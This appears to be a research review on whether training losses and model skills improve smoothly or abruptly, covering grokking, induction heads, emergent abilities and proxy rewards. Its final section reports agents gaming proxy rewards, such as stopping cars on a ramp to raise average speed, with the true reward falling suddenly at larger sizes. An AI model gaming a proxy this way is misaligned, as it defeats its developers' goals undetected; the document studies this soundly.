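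In these experiments, one loss is a predictable function of the other probably because different texts have a lot in common, including grammar, common words and ways of referring back to earlier passages. Training steps that help with one text therefore tend to help with the other, and no single skill controls the overall direction for long. Averaging alone would not be enough, because two averages could both change smoothly while one stalled and the other kept falling. The predictable relationship is harder to explain for English and code, yet models trained without any code still have predictable losses on it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that code may contain enough English to link the two, or that models develop general abilities such as learning from context, but they did not test these explanations.

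The curve for ARC-Easy hints at what happens with narrower material. The researchers suspect that its questions resemble a rare part of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or have trained for longer. That would explain why the ARC-Easy loss falls faster relative to the training loss as training goes on. The loss on an even rarer skill could start to fall later and then fall more steeply, without either effect being visible in the average loss.

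These experiments are therefore good evidence against jumps in broad prediction losses, at least after early training, but weak evidence about any particular skill. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Mamba model whose loss on the answers to ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the power law closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. A forecaster could have predicted that loss quite well without learning when the model would begin to answer better than chance.

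Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that individual tasks may improve steadily, level off or get worse as models grow, even when the average loss follows a smooth curve. They argue that averaging the losses on separate tokens discards useful information and that no simple family of curves fits every task. They therefore trained a neural network on the records of existing models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Individual tasks may thus be more predictable than they appear from simple formulas, though a low average error can still hide a few large errors.

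## Grokking: test error that falls long after training error

Losses on broad collections of text are smooth partly because they average over many skills, but the loss of a network learning only one rule has no such averaging. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the table's entries.

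The network got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the unseen entries until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Its loss on unseen entries rose for a long time before it fell. This late improvement is called grokking. It happened mainly when the training set was barely large enough. On a related task, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

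These numbers are better evidence for a long delay than for a sudden change. The rise in test accuracy began around step 100,000 and ended near step 1,000,000, so it may have taken up as much as nine-tenths of the run, though it looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis. Later work on addition gives better evidence of a sharp drop and shows what happens inside the network beforehand.

### How a network learns to add on a circle

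Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They then worked out from the weights how the trained network does the addition.

The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The middle of the network combines them using the identity

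$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for the sine, with $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The result is the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The last layer gives every candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is highest when $c$ is the correct sum, and wrapping round at 113 takes care of itself because the circle closes.

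A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. The gap is larger because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's output cut its loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

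They turned these deletions into two measures that they could apply to earlier versions of the network:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the output. It shows how well the trigonometric circuit would do without the memorised answers.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training entries after removing only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do without the circuit.

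| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed while the network shifted from memorised answers to the circuit. Excluded loss rose because the network was relying less on memorised answers for the training entries. Test loss stayed high even though the circuit had formed, because the memorised part still distorted the scores for unseen pairs. Weight decay then removed the memorised part, since the circuit can fit the training entries with smaller weights, and test loss fell sharply.

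The sudden drop in test error therefore followed a long, fairly gradual change inside the network. But both measures depend on the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 could not have calculated either measure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the drop would come.

### What training still optimises after memorisation

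With weight decay, the optimised loss is roughly

$$F_\lambda(w) = F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the training error, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent and approximate for the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used. When $F$ is close to zero, many different settings of the weights fit the training entries equally well. Moving between them leaves $F$ almost unchanged, so these are flat directions, and along them only the weight penalty has much of a slope. Test error can vary a great deal along the same directions, because the training entries do not determine how the network treats the others.

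*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this fact, but only $(1, 1)$ adds every pair of numbers correctly. Musat starts the model at $(-1, 1)$. The next table uses a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights and test inputs drawn at random with variance 1.

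| Weights | Training error | Weight penalty | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1)$, at the start | 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| $(0, 2)$, after memorising | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |
| $(1, 1)$, at the end | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the first stage, the optimised loss falls by 3.98 and test error by 2, a ratio of about 0.5. In the second, the optimised loss falls by only 0.02 and test error by 2, a ratio of 100. Test error can jump when plotted against the optimised loss only if this ratio rises. It rises here because the optimised loss has nearly stopped falling, while test error falls no faster than before.

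The second stage is also very slow. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, training error falls by more than 99.9% in the first unit of time, but test error then takes about 58 units to fall by 90%. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that, for a wide class of losses with weak weight decay, the system first fits the training data almost as if there were no penalty. It then drifts towards smaller weights over a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait.

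The theorem does not guarantee that test error improves. If the true rule in Musat's example had been "double the second number", the model would have had a test error of 0 after memorising, and weight decay would have raised it to 2. Weight decay helps only when the solution with small weights follows the true rule, as it does in modular addition.

The drift also does not explain why test loss dropped so sharply in the addition network. In Musat's example, test error falls by a constant percentage per unit of time after memorisation. The theory therefore explains the long delay better than the sudden drop that follows.

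Training on more of the table comes close to optimising the test loss directly. When Nanda and colleagues did this, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. This counts against statement 3, the claim that a loss would not jump if it were optimised directly.

### Other explanations of the delay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to the network starting in a "lazy" phase, in which it fits the training data with its initial features, much as a linear model would. Later it enters a "rich" phase and learns features that suit the task. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay if the initial features suit the task poorly, the network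 starts out lazy, and there is enough data to learn the rule but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

One way to test this explanation is to start the network outside the lazy phase. *Position* (2025) reports that reducing the initial weights or scaling down the network's output eliminates the delay in various settings. This is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show why so many networks need weight decay to leave the lazy phase.

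Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding can stop a network from learning before it finds the general rule. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities using exponentials. Once it gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which leaves its answers unchanged. But when the correct answer's score is about 17 ahead of the others, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds their contribution away. The recorded loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer. If this happens to enough training examples, learning stops.

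They tested this in two ways. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly made networks grok without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially, which shows that grokking does not require shrinking weights. They also built an optimiser that ignores the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights, which mostly scales up the scores. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorisation.

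The rounding and lazy-to-rich explanations are largely compatible. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains an important part of the delay, and add a reason why networks get stuck in it. Weight decay helps by stopping the scores from growing without limit. This explanation fits the evidence better than one based only on shrinking weights, at least for classifiers. But in regression, where the network predicts a number and larger outputs overshoot the target, Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking without weight decay.

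Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, instead treat grokking as a first-order transition, a switch between two competing solutions, like water freezing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that their simulations showed mixtures of the two states and hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on the direction from which the transition is approached. If this account is right, grokking may come with less warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that the old solution in a first-order transition can stay stable until the switch, so no smooth precursor is guaranteed.

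The addition circuit forms gradually, which doesn't fit well with a switch that happens without warning, but other networks might still go through a phase transition. A true phase transition should become sharper as the system grows, unlike a smooth crossover. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) bases its test on comparing systems of different sizes, and notes that a long delay followed by a sharp change isn't enough to tell the two apart. Some researchers compare grokking to the slow settling of glass, which would not be a phase transition.

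### Grokking outside arithmetic

*Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking in networks trained on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually weaker and the training set-ups were unusual. Long training does not always produce grokking, either. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps reached about 98% accuracy on sums like those it had seen but stayed at 0% on a held-out combination of digits. This was a single run, and the model could conceivably have improved with more training.

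Language-model pretraining is a harder case because the model sees most of its text only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They found groups of training texts whose loss had settled at a low level and matched them with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and at different times for different groups. Li and colleagues call this local grokking.

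The delay may be real, but the sudden rises are weak evidence. The benchmark questions were grouped by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that point. Sorting questions this way could produce the same jumps even if the benchmark improved smoothly. A low loss on text the model may not yet have seen also differs from memorising a fixed table over thousands of passes.

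OLMoE sends each piece of text through a selection of small subnetworks. Li and colleagues found that similar texts came to share routes through the model, and that each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. The absolute correlations between these measures and benchmark accuracy were 0.92 to 0.99, far more consistent than those for training loss. But the researchers calculated these correlations only from versions of the model saved after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Two quantities that both trend steadily over fewer than ten points will often correlate strongly, so the result shows that the measures can track an improvement under way but doesn't show that they can predict its start.

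### Attempts to predict the drop

Weight size is not much use as a warning sign, because it typically shifts too late. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the shift usually comes at or after the transition. In the addition network, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed, then fell sharply as test loss dropped.

Other measures may give earlier warnings, but few researchers have tested them on enough runs. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both warning times and false alarms, and a forecast should be judged on both. Its final test had only 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Even if none of those 12 had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 22%.

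Grokking can sometimes be predicted well in advance. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On digits, a forecaster that combined several internal measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. It gave about 18,000 steps' warning on new runs for which Howe had registered predictions beforehand.

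The same forecaster failed when Howe changed how the networks trained, for example by holding the size of their weights fixed. It had learned to use weight size to avoid false alarms, and weight size no longer indicated when grokking would happen. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps' warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on networks that only looked as if they were about to improve.

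Forecasting was harder for modular arithmetic, where some networks formed the complete internal structure and still never generalised. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised, and Howe found no forecaster that could keep false alarms to 5% on the modular arithmetic runs. A partly built circuit is therefore a reason to watch a network closely, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will follow. Howe's forecasts worked better for a copying skill in small language models, where researchers already knew which attention pattern tends to form first.

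## Language-model skills that appear suddenly

The copying skill that Howe forecast is the best-studied example of a language model improving abruptly. Researchers look for such changes either by tracking one model during training or by comparing finished models of different sizes. A jump during training happens to a single model, whose parameters move a little at each step. When researchers compare sizes, each point on the graph is a separate model with its own random start, so there may be no single model that jumped.

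### Induction heads

A transformer contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it takes from each earlier token. An induction head copies from earlier text. If the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which gives each token information about the one before it. Together, the two heads let a model that has read a rare surname once in a text complete it correctly the next time, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

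Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use what the model has already read, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This gap was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. At a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, compared with 1.16 times at a gap of 0.15. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers only 1–2% of training for the large models.

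The optimised loss fell slightly faster for a while, leaving a small bump in its curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that the bump from a narrower ability, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic. Some predictions also got worse after the change. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, so the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

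There is strong evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. Single-layer models normally cannot form them, because one head has to use another's output, and these models never improved much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it, single-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

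For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happen at about the same time, based on as few as 15 points during training. Both changes might result from something else the models learned at that moment, such as a general way of combining layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence for induction heads as robust but still calls the timing an "interesting coincidence".

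Copying is only a small part of what ordinary pretraining rewards, but rewarding it alone does not make it appear smoothly. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained only on sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the token before it. They first guessed uniformly, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to the correct rule, which uses how often each token has followed the current one. The simpler solution, based on overall token counts, seems to have delayed the correct one.

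Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such a delay more closely in transformers that learned to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. Every training step used new examples, so there was no gap between training and test loss, unlike in grokking. The network soon learned the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but it mostly repeated a single token in the other positions. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, while the share of attention on the right numbers was already rising.

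Gopalani and Hu then found that strengthening attention at the right positions shortened the plateau, and weakening it there lengthened the plateau. A network that started with already trained attention weights and token representations learned the rest quickly. Starting with already trained versions of the layers that process each token separately did not help. The loss that dropped suddenly was the training objective itself, which counts against statement 3, the claim that a loss would not jump if training targeted it directly.

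### Ten runs of the same model

Training one model many times shows whether a skill appears at the same point in training each time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved versions from throughout training. It covered five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size that differed in their seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting weights.

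For each training run, the skill was dated to the first saved version of the model that gave the correct next token as its most likely answer to a test prompt. One prompt contained a string and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Among successful runs, the skill appeared at widely different times, though earlier on average in larger models.

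In the plotted training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose steeply between one saved version of the model and the next. Saved versions are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the rise took less than 1% of the 143,000 steps, but it could have been fairly gradual within that interval.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same pattern on three other prompts, which tested completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. In many runs, the model never learned the last of these skills, even when it was about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

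To find out what had changed, they compared the last version without a skill with the first version that had it. They ran the earlier version with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later version's, and repeated this for every head. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most, all at once, recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could already do most of the necessary processing but was attending to the wrong tokens. In the copying example, one of the 16 heads attended to the previous token and another copied, the same combination as in an induction head.

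Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt makes success more likely, so it matters whether other prompts also depend on them. In the 410-million-parameter model, two copying prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, compared with one or two under random selection. This overlap supports a shared mechanism, although much of the mechanism differed between prompts. The model also learned to answer different prompts at different times within one run. A test with hundreds of prompts could therefore show a gradual rise even if the answer to each prompt changed suddenly.

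### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks that do. In their linear-map task, a small transformer reads 16 random bits and has to output another 16. Each output depends on three particular input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form the output is

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

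where $x$ is the input and each row of $A$ contains three ones. The matrix stays the same throughout training, and the network has to discover which three bits matter for each output.

The total loss stayed level for long periods and fell in several sharp drops. Each drop came from a single output bit, as the network learned one row of the matrix. In a drop the researchers examined closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on that row's bits. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

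The task is hard to learn gradually because partial knowledge is almost useless. Suppose an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11. A network that uses only bits 2 and 7 is right just half the time, because bit 11 is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Until the network combines all three bits, its predictions hardly improve, so the loss has little slope for gradient descent to follow.

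The number of possible patterns probably matters too. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32 input bits, the networks almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

When the researchers raised the network's attention scores for the relevant bits, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly and almost immediately. With eight relevant bits out of 16, a network without this help made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, and one with it finished in under 1,000. They also tested a task in which each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Without help, the plateau grew with the length of the row, but with help it lasted about 100 steps at any length.

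Training targeted the loss directly in both tasks, so these plateaus are further evidence against statement 3. Changing the architecture can also speed up learning. Networks with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns a fixed way of combining positions, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer, although it did worse on the task with rows of cells. How abruptly a skill appears therefore depends partly on the network. All the language models in this study had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were elementary, so the findings may not apply to the much larger models now in use.

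### Emergent abilities and how researchers score them

The best-known argument about sudden skills concerns models of different sizes. In 2022 researchers began to use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that small language models lack and large ones have. Under the definition that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating from the improvement seen in smaller models. If so, a developer could test every existing model and still not know which new skills the next one would have.

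Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, as the exact-match calculation shows. They tested this on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy at adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. They found the same pattern when the models multiplied two-digit numbers.

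They also used more test questions, because a small test can hide a weak ability. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance at both kinds of arithmetic.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these claims relied on either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the leaps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. They also created apparent leaps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable scores. The 92% figure is the share of claims that rest on the two suspect scores. Finding out how many of those leaps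 are artefacts would require rescoring each one.

Their survey of BIG-Bench also used an emergence score, which divides the total improvement by a typical improvement between neighbouring sizes:

$$E = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left((y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right)}}$$

The $y$ values are results for models in order of size, and the score $E$ is negative if performance falls. The researchers found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this method can miss obvious leaps. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so $E$ is 8.5. That is below the researchers' cut-off, despite the 70-point leap between the last two models. The survey may therefore have missed emergence under some of the other metrics.

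### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some thresholds remain even when performance is scored on a smoother scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of questions, models with equal pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

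Performance on eight of the twelve test sets improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which contain school maths problems.

For the two exam sets, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a 25% chance scores 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the pretraining loss reached the threshold, but did not fall below 0.75 until it did. Grading answers as right or wrong therefore did not create the threshold.

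However, performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumps. Testing only models with a loss above 2.2 would have given no reason to expect any improvement, but continuing to test as the loss fell would have revealed the rise well before it was complete. The value 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenization, so it is not a universal warning level.

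Part of the threshold on MMLU may come from the format. A model can learn the answer to a question before it learns to give the letter of the correct option. But performance on the reading test RACE, which has a similar format, improved from the start, and GSM8K is not multiple-choice. The researchers suspect that the four sets are harder, which is plausible but does not explain why their thresholds are all nearly the same.

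### One lucky run

Most studies train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed. In one experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not.

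Such clusters can turn a gradual change in the odds into a leap. Suppose a network that learns the skill scores 90%, one that does not scores 5%, and the chance of learning it rises steadily with size:

| Size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Possible scores from one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% |
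| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step, but a researcher with one run per size would see an 85-point jump at size 3. Another researcher might see the jump at size 2 or size 4, or might see the score jump and then fall back.

In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one series of models improved almost linearly with size while another jumped, although both used the same data and settings. In the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average changed more smoothly. The share of models with at least 20% accuracy also grew gradually for the most part.

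In one exception, success on longer numbers suddenly became possible when the networks grew from two layers to three. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. The threshold was real, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so testing a single run per size would probably put it in the wrong place.

The networks still separated into two clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a smoother score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This score changes continuously if the loss on each token does.

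Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, an open model family. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news mixed with different proportions of MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the models could not answer in the right format. At 10%, some stayed near zero accuracy and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so in every run with only 10% MMLU.

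When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the models' losses on MMLU also formed clusters, while their training losses formed a single smooth hump. Models with a similar optimised loss could therefore differ sharply on the second loss. Adding more MMLU questions brings training closer to optimising the second loss directly. This made success more likely, but at 10% the outcome was still mostly all or nothing. However, the experiment tested whether a damaged model could recover a skill, which may be easier or more erratic than learning it during ordinary pretraining.

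Models' scores can also cluster when two rules fit the same training examples. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut based on word order, and the two gave different answers only on the test sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100% on these sentences and some scored zero, while three-layer models clustered around 70%.

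These runs resemble a choice between two distant solutions, and the odds of each sometimes shifted abruptly. Average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of training sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that sudden jumps during training could cause the results of different runs to fall into clusters. If a skill appears suddenly at a random time and training stops at a fixed step, some runs end with the skill and others without it. Larger models tend to acquire it earlier, so more of them have it by the end. A developer could repeat small runs to estimate how the odds of acquiring the skill change with model size, but could not use them to predict the outcome of a single expensive run.

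### How many tasks improve predictably

Forecasts of individual skills also fail for reasons other than jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable trends. Performance followed a predictable curve, close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly, so the remaining 61% doesn't measure how common jumps are.

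Results on the same task can also vary between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no trend appeared in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but one did appear in a study with a wider range. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

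Lourie and colleagues still cited the 39% figure in October 2026, in their work on small-scale experiments. They add that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. Their own results suggest that poor tuning is another cause. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, even the pretraining loss followed no visible trend. With 64 a trend appeared, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings. Forecasts of individual skills have the same problem, so 39% may be too pessimistic for well-tuned models.

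### How much of the dispute is about metrics

The choice of score probably explains most of the early claims of leaps between model sizes. More than 90% of the leaps claimed on BIG-Bench relied on all-or-nothing scores, and the leaps that Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore, using GPT-3 and LaMDA, largely disappeared. But MMLU, which also uses all-or-nothing grading, still showed a threshold after rescoring, so the choice of score does not explain every case.

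A continuous score can also make a steady change look sudden. Baherwani and colleagues answer the metric argument by plotting the probability of the correct token, but this probability is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that token. If the loss falls steadily from 7 to 0 in seven equal steps, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 5%, 14%, 37% and 100%. On a graph, the probability looks almost flat for several steps and then rises sharply.

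The losses themselves provide better evidence. The loss on single outputs fell sharply in the linear-map task, losses formed clusters across seeds in the work by Zhao and colleagues, and the training loss curve bent as induction heads formed. The experiments with attention patterns also show a specific change inside the models. Metrics therefore explain much less of the abruptness during training than of the jumps between model sizes.

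It is less clear how often a sudden change in one skill makes a broad ability jump, since averaging over many skills smooths the total. A jump is more likely if many tasks depend on the same missing component, as seems to have happened with in-context learning and induction heads.

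## Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward

In most of the cases so far, the second loss eventually improved. It can also get much worse, particularly in reinforcement learning, where training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Developers who cannot measure what they want often reward a proxy instead. For example, a video site that wants satisfied users might reward watch time. Training then optimises the proxy reward, while the true reward, which scores what the developers want, is the second objective. Rewards are losses with the sign reversed, so the harmful jump here is a sudden fall in the true reward.

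If tristanm is right that developers will keep using proxies, it matters whether the true reward drifts away from the proxy or drops without warning. One older study found drift, and another found a drop without warning.

### Blocking the on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They devised nine proxy rewards and, for each, compared agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

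In one traffic simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving: they go as fast as they can but slow down when too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the remaining cars and receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars just ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy rewards high average speed instead of short commutes.

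Agents with small networks merge their cars onto the highway, which slows the traffic there slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous highway cars never have to slow down. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each car has a kilometre to travel, and a blocked car waits ten minutes.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
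| Speed of the highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average journey time | 50 s | 67 s |

With these invented numbers, the proxy improves by 19% while the average journey takes a third longer.

The true reward fell as networks grew under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward rose rapidly at the same threshold. If the networks had only switched between two strategies that tied on the proxy, the proxy reward would have changed smoothly there. The larger networks therefore seem to have found a strategy that was already better for the proxy, and that smaller networks had missed or could not carry out. Stopping a car is simple, so finding the strategy may have been harder than carrying it out, but the experiments do not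 separate the two explanations. Each network was also a separate training run, so luck may have affected where the threshold appeared.

In the fifth case, the true reward did not fall suddenly. The proxy for blood-sugar control measured only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward measured the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks used more than that for each visit they avoided. The cost can rise gradually with the dose, without any change of strategy.

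Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree would not have revealed most of these problems. The researchers measured the correlation between the two over 30 simulated episodes, both early in training and at the agent's best proxy score. It was negative in the highway example but strongly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell. A correlation measured on an agent's current behaviour contains little information about a strategy it has not yet tried.

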